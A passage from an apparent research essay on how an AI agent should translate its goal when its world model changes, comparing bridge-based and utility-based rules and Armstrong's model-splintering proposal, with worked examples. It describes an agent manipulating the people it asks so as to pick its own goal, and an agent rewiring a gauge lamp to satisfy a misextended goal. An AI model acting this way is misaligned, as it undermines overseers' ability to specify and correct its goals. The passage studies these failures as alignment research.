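A commenter on Colthurst's reposted piece defends composition by pointing out that de Blanc's φ is stochastic. If φ's probabilities shift gradually from one new state to the next, V₁ does not have to jump.

On Colthurst's line, a bridge could send new position 10k + j to old position k with probability 1 − j/10 and to k + 1 with probability j/10. Position 47 would then map to old position 4 with probability 0.3 and old position 5 with probability 0.7, so it would be worth 4.7. This reproduces x/10 exactly up to position 90. Beyond 90, the bridge would need an old position 10, which doesn't exist. No average of old utilities can exceed 9, so the agent remains indifferent between 90 and 99, which was the original complaint.

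Spreading the old positions over the whole line avoids the flat stretch. If each position x is mapped to a blend of old positions worth x/11, then 99 corresponds to old position 9 alone and the agent goes to the end. But position 90 becomes old position 8 with probability 0.82 and old position 9 with probability 0.18, although by assumption the agent has learned that it is part of old position 9. De Blanc can use this defence because he constructs φ, but someone who agrees with Colthurst that φ comes from the evidence cannot.

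It also matters whether de Blanc's criterion would choose a gradual bridge. In the corridor that grew from four cells to five, the best bridge blended only the middle cell. With U = (0, 1, 2, 3), it gives new utilities of (0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3). These rise at every step, so the agent still goes to the right end, but they aren't evenly spaced like (0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25, 3). The spacing affects which gambles the agent accepts. For example, it might have to choose between cell 4 for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of cell 5 and a 30% chance of cell 1. An agent with the bridge's utilities takes the gamble (2.1 against 2), while one with evenly spaced utilities declines it (2.1 against 2.25).

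The hundred-position line is harder to check. If a move covers one position in each model, then ten new moves cover the distance of one old move, and de Blanc leaves models with differently sized time steps to future work. Sensors could settle part of the question. If the agent can see when it is at the right end, as it can in the corridor, then Colthurst's floor map has an infinite score, because it predicts that the agent will see the end from positions 90 to 98. A bridge that fits the observations has to treat 99 differently from 98, and composition can then send the agent to the end without a prior. The staircase objection still stands if the agent has no such sensor.

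### Giving utilities for some states and learning the rest

De Blanc suggested something close to the shortest-utility rule in his closing remarks. His method separates uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about which state the world is in according to that model. He notes that one could remove this distinction by specifying a single model, giving utilities for only some of its states, and having the agent generalise the utility function to the rest. The states with given utilities act like the overlap in what Armstrong calls a "natural refactoring", and the agent needs no bridge for the others. De Blanc offers no method for generalising, but he recommends finding out how people do it when their view of the world changes.

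Colthurst says his approach is very similar to Daniel Dewey's. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) addressed a different problem. He argued that agents built to maximise a reward signal would often work against human goals, and proposed "value learners" instead. A value learner can pursue a utility function it doesn't know at the start, provided its designers tell it what counts as evidence about that function. According to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, an encyclopaedia entry that quotes Dewey's central passage, the designers give the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, given the agent's history of interactions. The agent then calculates expected value over the whole pool.

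An agent changing models could use the old values on the overlap as the evidence. Dewey's agent would still differ from Colthurst's, which adopts only the most probable function. Suppose the line agent gives the staircase a probability of 0.6 and x/10 a probability of 0.4. Colthurst's agent adopts the staircase and is indifferent between positions 90 and 99. Dewey's agent values position 90 at 9 and position 99 at 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9.9 = 9.36, so it goes to the end. Even a small probability for x/10 would lead it there, because the staircase's value never falls as the position increases.

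That makes Dewey's version safer when two candidates are nearly tied in length, as these are. The shortest-utility rule keeps only the shortest candidate and ignores the fact that another was only one symbol longer. Dewey's version does need a common scale, since one function's numbers could otherwise dominate the other's. Here, both functions give the multiples of 10 the same values, which sets the scale.

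### Keeping the evaluation and giving up the old states

The case for translating the utility function directly assumes that the programmer had an evaluation in mind, such as "further along is better", and used the old model's states because no others were available. If so, a translation into a model with better states should keep the evaluation and can drop the old states. A rule that gives every new state its value through an old one preserves the old model's limits along with the goal.

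*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives a legal example that shows the attraction. American law traditionally gave landowners control over everything above their land, to an indefinite height. Translated into the old terms, an aeroplane passing over a farm is a trespasser. Congress instead declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Justice Douglas observed that otherwise every transcontinental flight would invite countless trespass suits. Sotala suggests that the new limit on ownership seemed acceptable because it did little to weaken landowners' position and made a new kind of travel possible.

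The same example counts against using length to find the evaluation. "Nobody may cross above the land" and "nobody may cross low enough to interfere with the owner's use of it" would have given the same verdicts in ordinary disputes before there were aircraft, and the first is shorter. Sotala similarly concludes that a black-box record of preferences can't support a judgement like the one Congress made, because it leaves out the reasons for those preferences. He proposes that human values are concepts covering situations in which people have previously received rewards. A system would then learn those values by studying where the rewards come from, whereas the shortest-utility rule uses only the old verdicts.

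For people, the old states may also be more than a way to express values. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz accepts that an agent could in principle derive its set of states from explicit values and probabilities, but she argues that this derivation depends on assumptions that human cognition doesn't meet, and that for us the set of states is part of the basis of valuing. Artificial agents with hand-written goals are closer to the case she accepts in principle, but their programmers are people, and how they divided the world into states may be evidence of what they cared about.

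Suppose the agent on Colthurst's line drives a lorry, and old position 9 is a loading bay. Anywhere in the bay will do, so the programmer deliberately made it one position. The staircase is then the correct translation, and x/10 wrongly adds a preference for the far wall. This mistake would often be harmless, since a lorry parked at 99 is still in the bay, but it would matter if reaching the wall involved risk. Suppose the lorry is at 90 and can attempt a manoeuvre with a 95% chance of ending at 99 and a 5% chance of ending outside the bay at 80. An agent using x/10 would attempt it (9.805 against 9), while one using the staircase would stay where it was (8.95 against 9). The ten numbers in U are the same whether the programmer chose the coarse positions on purpose or had nothing finer available.

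## When the two rules must agree and when they diverge

Both rules reproduce the old utilities on the overlap D, so V₁(s) and V₂(s) both equal U(q(s)) for every s in D. If D contains every new state, the rules agree everywhere. Otherwise, they can differ only on new states outside D, and the definitions limit how they can differ there.

The four results below are derived here from those definitions, not taken from other writers. In each, "a constant" means a number of bits that depends on the programming language but not on U, φ or V.

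### Derivation 1: every bridge supplies a candidate for V

1. An admissible bridge satisfies φ(s) = q(s) for every s in D.
2. Applying U to both sides gives U(φ(s)) = U(q(s)), which is the condition V has to meet. So U∘φ, the function that applies φ and then U, is a candidate for the shortest-utility rule.
3. A program for U∘φ can consist of a program for φ, a program for U, and a fixed instruction to feed the output of φ into U.
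4. The shortest V is no longer than any other candidate, so

K(V₂) ≤ K(U) + K(φ\*) + constant

Step 3 works only if the machine can detect where the program for φ ends. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore define K using prefix-free programs, where no valid program is the beginning of another. Without that condition, 0000 could be read as 00 followed by 00, or as 0 followed by 000.

Formulas in the eight-symbol language are also prefix-free, but the language can't compute something once and use it twice, so the bound can fail there. Suppose U is "exactly one of p and r", which takes 24 bits, and the bridge needs 30 bits for p and 3 for r. U and the bridge total 57 bits, but their composition takes 78 because it contains the formula for p twice. A general-purpose language avoids this repetition by storing the result.

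V₂ can be much shorter than the bound. Suppose U is an irregular table of 10,000 bits and the overlap contains 20 of a thousand new states. V needs only a few hundred bits to list those 20 states, at about 10 bits each, and their utilities, and to return 0 everywhere else. The more complicated the old goal, the more bits an agent using the shortest-utility rule can save by discarding it.

### Derivation 2: a bridge chosen with sight of the goal can imitate any V in the old range

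Now suppose the agent may look at U while choosing φ, and φ only has to preserve utilities on the overlap, so the condition φ(s) = q(s) becomes U(φ(s)) = U(q(s)). Suppose also that the old model has finitely many states with exact utilities, so a program can check whether two utilities are equal.

1. Take any V that matches the old utilities on D and uses only values that U takes.
2. Let ψ(s) be the first old state, in some fixed order, whose utility is V(s).
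3. Then U(ψ(s)) = V(s) for every new state, so ψ is an allowed bridge. Given U, a program for ψ is a program for V plus a fixed search, so K(ψ|U) is at most K(V|U) plus a constant.
4. In the other direction, any allowed φ becomes the utility function U∘φ at a constant cost, again given U.

The shortest allowed bridge and the shortest allowed V therefore have the same length up to a constant, provided that both lengths are conditional on U and V stays within U's range:

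min K(φ|U) = min K(V|U) ± constant

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) defines this conditional length for both functions and strings. For strings, it also states the conditional invariance theorem, under which changing the language changes K(y|x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x or y. So the choice of language doesn't matter more when the U given as input is long.

In de Blanc's corridor, where the goal is the right end, ψ would map new cells 1 through 4 to old cell 1 and new cell 5 to old cell 4. This gives utilities of (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), the same as his own bridge. But ψ wrongly predicts that the agent will see the left end from cells 2, 3 and 4. With no overlap to respect, the same construction would also produce a bridge for an agent that wanted the left end. If a bridge only has to preserve utilities, V can be any function whose values lie in U's range.

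Sutter and colleagues proved a similar theorem about neural networks, in which an unrestricted map can make almost any pair match. They also found that a perfect match needed a simpler map as training went on. A map's length can therefore be informative even when its existence is not, as long as the map has to fit something besides the goal.

### Derivations 3 and 4: what composition cannot express

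The third derivation concerns the range of V₁. A bridge to single old states yields only values that U already takes. A probabilistic bridge yields averages of them:

V₁(s) = Σ φ(i|s) U(i)

where φ(i|s) is the probability of old state i. The probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1, so V₁(s) lies between the lowest and highest values of U. On Colthurst's line, for instance, no bridge can give position 99 the value 9.9. Rescaling V doesn't remove the limit, because two overlap states with different utilities are enough to fix the scale.

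However, a new state can be given any utility between those limits. To give it a utility 30% of the way from the lowest to the highest, φ can send it to the best old state with probability 0.3 and to the worst with probability 0.7. This extends the second derivation to probabilistic bridges. The result is just as implausible as a description of the world, because it treats every new state as a lottery between the best and worst old states.

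In the fourth derivation, if φ(s) = φ(t), then U(φ(s)) = U(φ(t)), so the agent is indifferent between any two new states that φ sends to the same old state. If there are more new states than old ones, a bridge that maps each new state to a single old state must send at least two to the same one, but V₂ can still rank them differently.

### Where the divergence comes from

The second derivation makes the two minimum lengths equal by dropping a requirement that the shortest-bridge rule normally imposes. An ordinary bridge has to preserve which old state each overlap state corresponds to, and under de Blanc's test it also has to preserve predictions. U does not depend on many of these distinctions, so a function that only has to match U can leave them out. The two rules can also diverge because V may take values that U never took.

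Bisimulation, an idea used in work on abstraction in reinforcement learning, gives a way to count the distinctions. The form in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) puts two states of a model in the same group if every action earns the same immediate reward from both and gives the same probability of moving into each group. In de Blanc's old corridor, with a reward for being at the right end, this puts all four cells in separate groups, because they lie at different distances from that end. Grouping by utility alone leaves two groups, the right end and everywhere else. A bridge has to distinguish all four groups, while V only has to distinguish these two.

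*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares bisimulation with grouping states by the future reward they lead to. Bisimulation is finer because it must match transitions between states as well as rewards. The paper also examines a method that weights states by how often the agent visits them. This method can merge the entire task into a single state if the agent's policy never brings it any reward. The shortest-utility rule has a similar weakness when every overlap state has the same utility, because a constant utility function then fits.

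### When a bridge is sure to exist

The bound in the first derivation is useful only if the agent can find an admissible bridge. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that, under certain conditions, one model's concepts must be functions of another's. They consider two models that make the same predictions about some observable quantities but explain them with different latent (unobserved) variables. In both models, two observables, X₁ and X₂, must be independent given the latent variable, a condition they call mediation.

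The old latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of the new one if and only if it also satisfies a redundancy condition, meaning that one can work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The condition is sufficient because the new latent variable carries all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, which then includes the old one. It is necessary because the new model could use either X₁ or X₂ as its latent variable, so the old one must be recoverable from each.

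Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, with X₁ and X₂ as the detailed states of two well-separated portions. Either portion is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the two detailed states are independent. If U depends only on a quantity like this, a function that translates U exists, although the theorem doesn't show that the function is short.

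Redundancy also reduces the harm when the two rules choose different functions. Suppose the shortest bridge leads to "the temperature of the whole gas" and the shortest V is "the temperature of the left half". These differ only in states to which the equilibrium model assigns no probability, such as a gas with one half hotter than the other. But an agent with a heater could produce such a state. The theorem describes which concepts survive a change of model, and an agent's actions may take the world outside the conditions both models described.

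### One overlap and two stories

The eight-symbol language is small enough to show the divergence in full. The new states have four yes-or-no features, a, b, c and d, so 1110 means that a, b and c hold and d does not. The old states have two features, p and r. The goal is U = p AND r, which is 1 if both hold and 0 otherwise. The overlap contains 0000, 1000, 0100 and 1110, and on these four states p = a and r = b.

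For p, the bridge must use a formula with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 on the four overlap states, in that order. The only 3-bit formula that fits is a. For r, the values are 0, 0, 1, 1, and the only 3-bit formula that fits is b. The shortest bridge therefore takes 6 bits and gives the utility function AND a b, which takes 9 bits. V must have the values 0, 0, 0, 1 on the same states, and the 3-bit formula c has them.

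| New states | In the overlap | V₁ = AND a b | V₂ = c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000, 1000, 0100 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1110 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0001, 1001, 0101 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 1111 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 1100, 1101 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 0010, 0011, 1010, 1011, 0110, 0111 | no | 0 | 1 |

The rules disagree on eight of the sixteen states, although the overlap contains a counterpart for every old state.

Suppose the agent runs a pumping station with two tanks. Features a and b represent whether each tank is full, c whether a lamp on the control panel is lit, and d whether the night shift is on duty. The old model included only the tanks, and the programmer wanted both full. The lamp is a gauge meant to light when both tanks are full. Under the shortest-bridge rule, the agent keeps filling the tanks, whereas under the shortest-utility rule its goal is to have the lamp lit, which it could achieve equally well by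 filling both tanks or by rewiring the lamp while they are empty.

Now suppose the agent looks after a patient. Features a and b are a normal temperature and a returning appetite, c is true when the infection has cleared, and d is still the night shift. The old model had only a and b, which the programmer valued as signs of recovery. The shortest bridge now gives the wrong goal, because an agent using it could get full utility by giving one drug to lower the temperature and another to stimulate the appetite while the infection continued. The shortest V is "the infection has cleared", which is what the programmer cared about.

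The overlap, its map q, the old utilities and all the description lengths are the same in both stories. Any rule that depends only on these gives the same answer in both, so it must be wrong in one of them.

Adding causal information helps less than one might expect. The tanks control the lamp, whereas the infection controls the signs, so the agent might value causes over effects. That rule would fail if a and b were two switches wired in series and c were the lamp they control, in a room where somebody wants to read. The old model had only the switches, and the causal structure is the same as at the pumping station, but here the lamp is what matters.

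### What each further piece of evidence does

The second derivation also shows up in this example. If a bridge only has to preserve utilities, it can use the formula c for both p and r, which takes 6 bits, as the honest bridge does. The bridge that uses c sends 1000 and 0100 to the old state where neither feature holds, which is wrong for both. Seven 6-bit bridges preserve the four utilities, and they lead to four different utility functions: c, AND a b, AND a c, and AND b c. Only the bridge that uses a for p and b for r agrees with q.

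Because q identifies old states and not just utilities, the shortest-bridge rule can work from less experience. If the overlap lacks 1110, the agent knows of no case in which both tanks were full. The shortest bridge is still a and b, so the agent recovers the goal AND a b. But all the known utilities are now 0, and the shortest V could be 0, c or d, which tie at 3 bits. An agent that chose the constant 0 would stop caring about the tanks.

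A larger overlap can make the rules agree. If the agent learns that 1100 corresponds to the old state with both features, c no longer fits and the shortest V becomes AND a b, so the rules agree on all sixteen states. If the agent learns instead that 0010 corresponds to the old state with neither feature, c again doesn't fit, but AND a b, AND a c and AND b c tie for shortest at 9 bits.

Agreement on AND a b is the right outcome in the pumping station, but for the patient it preserves the mistake. The old model described a patient only by the two signs, so the old counterpart of "both signs present, infection not cleared" is the state with utility 1, and any V that matches it has to rate that patient as recovered. The shortest-utility rule did well in the patient example because the agent knew too few counterparts to force the rule to keep the old description.

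### How the choice of features changes the answer

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) reach a similar conclusion about inferring what a person wants from what they do. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. The shortest pairs that fit someone's behaviour include absurd ones. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation, and the planner always takes the largest immediate reward. A third pair reverses both the reward and the planner of the second.

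These pairs are short because one short program can compute the behaviour from any pair that fits it, and another can build the absurd pair from the behaviour. Each absurd pair is therefore within a constant of the minimum length. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also gives a pair of nearly the same length with the opposite reward function. An agent changing models has less freedom, because its U is fixed and the overlap rules out a reversed goal on the known states. But outside the overlap, it also has to choose between explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that simplicity is not enough without "normative assumptions", which no amount of observation can supply.

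They also point out that somebody could choose a language in which the intended pair has the code 0 and every other pair is very long. The pumping station shows that a much less contrived change can be enough. Replace feature c, "the lamp is lit", with e, "the lamp is wrong", meaning that it is lit when it should be dark or dark when it should be lit. The sixteen states are the same, and each feature can be worked out from the others. On the overlap the lamp is never wrong, so e is always 0. The shortest V is now AND a b at 9 bits. Written in the obvious way, "the lamp is lit" takes 36 bits:

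AND OR e AND a b NOT AND e AND a b

This one change of feature makes the shortest-utility rule agree with the shortest-bridge rule everywhere. The same change in the patient's model, where e means "the signs are misleading", switches the agent from the right goal to the wrong one.

A bridge can be manipulated in the same way. Suppose the new model replaces a with f, "exactly one of a and d holds". Since d is 0 throughout the overlap, f matches a there, and the shortest formula for p becomes f. The composed utility now depends on the night shift and differs from AND a b on four of the sixteen states. The invariance theorem does not help with examples this small.

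### The price of an exception

The two-part version of the shortest-utility rule lets V get some known cases wrong, at a price. Following the formula in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), an agent with recorded utilities u₁ to uₙ in known cases s₁ to sₙ minimises

L(V) − log₂ Q_V(u₁…uₙ | s₁…sₙ)

where L(V) is the length of the formula and Q_V is the probability the rule gives to the recorded utilities.

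If utilities are only 0 or 1, the agent can correct a rule by stating where it is wrong. Boullé, Clérot and Hue (2016), in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)*, analyse a suitable code. It first gives the number of exceptions, k, which can be anything from 0 to n and so takes log₂(n + 1) bits. It then states which of the possible sets of k cases is the right one. For 3 exceptions in 1,000 cases, the cost is

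log₂ C(1000, 3) + log₂ 1001 = 27.3 + 10.0 = 37.3 bits

There are C(1000, 3), or about 166 million, ways to choose three cases out of a thousand. A simpler code that treats each case as an independent event with a 0.3% chance of being an exception needs 39.4 bits. It is longer because it can also encode records with a different number of exceptions.

Stating that a rule has no exceptions takes the same 10 bits, so three exceptions add a net 27.3 bits. An agent should accept them only if they shorten the formula by more than that, or at least ten symbols in the eight-symbol language. Exceptions to a bridge take slightly more bits because the agent also has to name the correct old state. With four old states, there are three alternatives for each exception, which adds 4.8 bits for three exceptions.

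The next table applies the code to the pumping station, assuming that the lamp is sometimes wrong about the tanks and that AND a b is always right.

| Known cases | Lamp misreadings | Total for c | Total for AND a b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 14.3 bits | 14.7 bits |
| 100 | 1 | 16.3 bits | 15.7 bits |
| 1,000 | 0 | 13.0 bits | 19.0 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 | 22.9 bits | 19.0 bits |
| 1,000 | 3 | 40.3 bits | 19.0 bits |

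The formulas differ by only 6 bits, so a single misreading makes the agent reject the lamp once there are more than 64 cases. With fewer cases the agent keeps the lamp, because identifying one case out of 50, for example, takes fewer than 6 bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the same effect in neural networks. It treats their training as two-part compression and predicts that the features a network prefers will depend on how much data it has seen. The number of cases matters only if some of them separate the lamp from the tanks. After a thousand cases without a misreading, c is still ahead by 6 bits, as it was after the original four.

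Tolerating exceptions can also lead the agent to treat a rare part of the goal as noise, because new states that resemble the exceptions get their values from the rule. The number of bits needed to encode an exception doesn't depend on its importance. Encoding three cases in which a tank burst took 27.3 bits, the same as encoding three in which somebody misread a dial. With a finer scale of utilities, a designer could choose a Q_V that assigns more bits to large errors than to small ones, but would then have to decide how much each kind of mistake matters.

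## The case for choosing neither when several extensions fit

No rule that returns a single utility function can give the right answer for both the pumping station and the patient. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that an agent should find out how many reasonable extensions its goal has before adopting one. If it finds several, it should list them, ask people which one they meant, or choose actions that are acceptable under all of them.

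### Models, refinements and refactorings

In Armstrong's formalism, a model has three parts, M = (F, E, Q). F is a set of features, such as colour or temperature, with the values each can take. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values that can occur in the model, which correspond to the states of an ontology. Q is a probability distribution that gives the chance of one fact given another. The ideal gas law is an example of Q, since it gives the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and amount.

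A refinement is a new model that covers everything the old one covered and is at least as good there. Every old state must have at least one new counterpart under the partial map q. To compare the two models, Armstrong puts questions about old states to the new model:

Q₀\*(A | B) = Q\*( q⁻¹(A) | q⁻¹(B) )

Q\* is the new model's distribution, and q⁻¹(A) is the set of new states whose old counterpart is in A. The new model is a refinement if Q₀\* is at least as good as Q on some mix of accuracy and simplicity.

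Suppose the old model is the ideal gas law. For one mole of any gas in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin, it predicts a pressure of 24.9 bar. The new model adds molecular features such as size and uses the van der Waals equation, which gives 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide. The map q drops the added features, so containers of either gas map to the same old state. If half the containers hold nitrogen and half hold carbon dioxide, Q₀\* gives that old state an even chance of each pressure, which is more accurate than predicting 24.9 bar every time.

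A refactoring of U is any V that agrees with U on the overlap, as the shortest-utility rule requires, and a natural refactoring must also be simple. In his fuller version, Armstrong allows V and U to be only approximately equal on the overlap, and requires V to have a simple definition in terms of simple features. The refinement splinters U if there is no natural refactoring, or if there are several that differ more than slightly from each other.

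### Features that splinter and goals that splinter

A feature splinters when q has no single natural extension to a bridge, which is a map from all the new states to the old ones. A reward splinters when the old reward has no single natural extension to all the new states, so V is not unique. Either kind of splintering can happen without the other. If "natural" meant "shortest", each kind would leave one of the two rules without a clear winner.

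| Natural bridges | Natural utility functions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| one | one | A model of the planets gains a feature for their rotation, and the goal concerns only their positions |
| one | several | At the pumping station, the shortest bridge leads to "both tanks are full", but "the lamp is lit" is a shorter utility function |
| several | one | In the five-cell corridor, the two simple bridges disagree about cell 3, but both make the right end the goal |
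| several | several | Rubes and bleggs, described below |

The case in the second row can arise only when the goal combines features. If the goal is only that one yes-or-no feature should hold, a formula for the feature is also a formula for the goal, so the goal can't splinter unless the feature does.

In episode 18 of AXRP (2022), Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, Armstrong gives examples from the history of physics. Inertial mass had only one real successor after relativity. Temperature has had at least two: the physicist's definition in terms of energy and entropy, and the sensation of heat and cold that neuroscientists study. The Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor, although the prediction that a stone thrown into a pond will sink still holds. A goal about stones would therefore have survived the change of physics, while a goal about elemental fire would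 have had no natural refactoring.

### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong's main example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. A factory handles rubes, which are red, smooth cubes that don't glow, and bleggs, which are blue, furred eggs that do. The programmer knows only the labels "rube" and "blegg" and wants the agent to collect rubes. The agent's new model has four two-valued features: colour, texture, shape and whether the object glows.

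Four such features give 16 kinds of object, and the agent has seen two of them, one a rube and the other a blegg. A classification that fits must keep those two labels but can put each of the other 14 kinds in either class, so 2¹⁴, or 16,384, classifications fit. In the eight-symbol language, which has a letter for each of "red", "smooth", "cube" and "dark", each of these four letters is a 3-bit formula that fits, so the four tie for shortest. No 6-bit formula fits, and the 9-bit formulas add twelve more classifications, such as "red and smooth" and "red or smooth".

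If utilities can be any number, infinitely many candidates fit, since any weighted sum of the four features works if the weights add up to 1. One of Armstrong's examples is cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red.

| Object | Red | Smooth | Cube | Dark | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rube with fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
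| Blue rube | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red blegg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The weighted sum gives redness the wrong sign but works perfectly in training. It can even work when the agent sees only an object's colour, because the agent infers from Q that a red object is almost certainly a smooth, dark cube and so is worth 1. The fault appears when these features no longer occur together. An agent with this utility function could double the value of every rube it owned by painting it blue.

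The four one-feature candidates agree only on the two familiar kinds. If the world contains only those two kinds, all the refactorings are equally good and nothing has splintered. Adding features to a model therefore puts the goal in doubt only if the agent might meet or make an object that mixes the features.

### Why simplicity has to come in

Suppose a factory has a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, and one more ordinary rube arrives. One utility function counts every red object. Another counts every red object except the new rube. Both are refactorings because they agree on everything the agent has seen, but they disagree about the new rube. The same construction works for any later object, and even for a familiar one a few seconds after training ends, if the states include the time. Without a simplicity condition, almost any addition to the world would splinter every goal, so the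 agent would learn nothing from being told that its goal had splintered.

The exception resembles "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. In the factory example, a length criterion removes such exceptions because picking out one object in a trillion takes about 40 bits. But the criterion would fail in a language that had "grue" as a basic word.

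Filan presses the same point in the interview, using the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions. The blockchain reaches a new record length almost every day, and any concept could in principle reverse its meaning at the next block. Armstrong agrees that models splinter constantly and that the number of possible extensions keeps growing, but he thinks the number of useful and acceptable ones does not. He would ignore a reversal unless a person's behaviour pointed to it, such as talk of cashing out on a particular date.

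### Listing the candidates and asking people

An agent can't list 16,384 candidates for every concept, and the number grows very quickly as features are added. It can narrow the list by checking which features occur separately in practice. If the only new kinds at the factory are blue rubes and red bleggs, four classifications fit instead of 16,384. "Smooth", "cube" and "dark" then give the same answers, so the only useful question is whether colour matters. Armstrong told AXRP that he came to this idea through experiments with images, in which unlabelled examples showed which features could occur separately.

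If all 16 kinds occur, the agent can still decide between the four shortest candidates with two questions. It first asks about a smooth red egg that glows. A "yes" leaves "red" and "smooth", a "no" leaves "cube" and "dark", and the second question decides between the remaining two. Deciding between all the classifications would take 14 questions, one for each unseen kind.

The short method assumes that the right answer is on the list. Suppose the programmer would call something a rube if it had at least three of a rube's four typical features. The answer to the first question is then "no". If the agent next asks about a furred blue cube that glows, it gets another "no" and concludes that rubes are whatever is dark, which is wrong for five of the 16 kinds of object. A third question, about a dark egg that is otherwise like a blegg, would have exposed the mistake, so an agent should use some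 of its questions to test the list itself.

Armstrong also proposed a measure of how badly a reward has splintered. Each candidate V gets a weight w(V), which is higher if V fits the known cases closely and has a short description. Let m(V) be the highest expected value of V that the agent could reach if it maximised V. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, the measure is

Σ w(V) m(V) − m( Σ w(V) V )

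The first term is what the agent could achieve on average if it knew which candidate was right. The second is the best it can do if it must act on the weighted mixture. If the weights are its probabilities for the candidates, the difference is the expected value of perfect information, which is the most the agent should give up to learn for certain which candidate is right.

Suppose the agent can make one object and puts a weight of ¼ on each one-feature candidate. If it can make an ordinary rube, every candidate gives that rube the maximum of 1, so the measure is 1 − 1 = 0 and the agent has no reason to ask. If it can make only a red blegg or a smooth blegg, the measure is ½ − ¼ = ¼, so a full answer is worth a quarter of a rube. The agent needs an answer only when the candidates recommend different actions, which addresses the worry that, under Armstrong's proposal, an agent whose models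 are always splintering would never stop asking questions.

Asking also has limits, because the people asked may not have an answer. Armstrong's *"Generalised" models* gives the example of a Croatian communist who was a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Such a person could hold strong preferences about all three loyalties without ever having ranked them, and the break-up of Yugoslavia a few years later brought them into conflict. If asked in 1985 which he would choose, he might have given an answer, but he would have formed it on the spot.

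That makes it easy for a capable agent to steer the answers. It might foresee that people will call a red egg a rube if it's shown in a row of rubes and a blegg if it's shown in a row of bleggs. It can then choose its own goal by choosing the row, and get people to approve it. Armstrong suggests training the agent on questions that people have marked as honest or manipulative, though he accepts that it could eventually steer those judgements too. At that stage people have nothing left to teach it, and he would have it continue on its own judgement with extra caution.

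### Acting while several candidates remain

If the agent can't get an answer, or while it waits for one, it can act conservatively. In the interview, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the candidates' values. He had earlier suggested a smoothed version of the minimum, which ranks an action by the lowest value any candidate assigns it. These methods can lead to different choices. Suppose the remaining candidates are "red" and "cube", and the factory can follow one of three plans.

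| Plan | Red objects | Cubes | Average | Minimum | Sum of log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 red eggs | 120 | 0 | 60 | 0 | −∞ |
| 55 red eggs and 30 red cubes | 85 | 30 | 57.5 | 30 | 11.3 |
| 40 red cubes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10.6 |

An agent that averages the candidates makes the 120 eggs, just as one that had settled on "red" would, and produces nothing of value if the programmer wanted cubes. An agent that uses the minimum makes the 40 red cubes. One that uses logarithms chooses the mixed plan, because logarithms penalise total failure without limit but allow a moderate loss on one candidate in return for a large gain on the other. Armstrong defends this by observing that people mostly have diminishing returns. Nobody knows how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but few of the answers people would give lead to a world without art or without people.

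Conservatism can also make the concept very narrow. Under the minimum of the four one-feature candidates, only an ordinary rube counts as a rube, so the agent excludes all 14 unseen kinds. If rubes were dangerous and the agent had to avoid making them, the same caution would lead it to avoid every kind except the ordinary blegg. An agent therefore can't use one cautious definition of "rube" for every goal.

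Another form of caution is to penalise unfamiliar states directly, for example by adding a multiple of log Q(s) to the utility of each state s, so that states that were improbable in training score badly. Armstrong thinks this is almost certainly too restrictive. Every moment after training has a date that never occurred in training, so the agent would be penalised whatever it did. He would let designers name features that may vary freely, but warns that each one gives the agent another way to go wrong.

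None of these methods works when the candidates are exact opposites. Filan imagines a person who wants a high bank balance, and a rival reading in which he wants a low one once the blockchain reaches a certain length. If the balance can be anything from 0 to 100, averaging rates every balance equally, while taking the minimum or using logarithms selects exactly 50, which is not the goal under either reading. Armstrong replies that a preference for the reversal would have shown in the person's behaviour. He concedes that conservative combination is "more a placeholder than a full method" and that it works poorly with strictly antagonistic values.

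### What a single answer costs

The two simple bridges for the five-cell corridor are equally long. With the inner-cell goal, both give cell 4 full value, but only one also gives cell 3 full value. If the agent arbitrarily keeps the bridge that doesn't, it has no preference between alternating between cells 4 and 5 and alternating between cells 4 and 3. If it remembered both bridges, it would choose cell 3, because that route earns the maximum under both translations. De Blanc's blended bridge produced the same preference for cell 3, which makes good sense as a hedge between the two translations, though it had no basis as a translation of the goal.

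The shortest-utility rule has similar trouble with near-ties, such as the one between x/10 and the staircase for the lorry at position 90. If an agent averages the two functions with equal weights, the risky manoeuvre is worth 9.38 and staying put is worth 9, so the agent would attempt the manoeuvre, as would one that had settled on x/10. An agent using the minimum of the two functions would stay put, as would one that had settled on the staircase. Armstrong's measure is 0.025 here, so the agent should ask the programmer only if asking would lose it very little utility. An agent that had kept only x/10 would assign asking a value of zero.

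### Objections to the proposal

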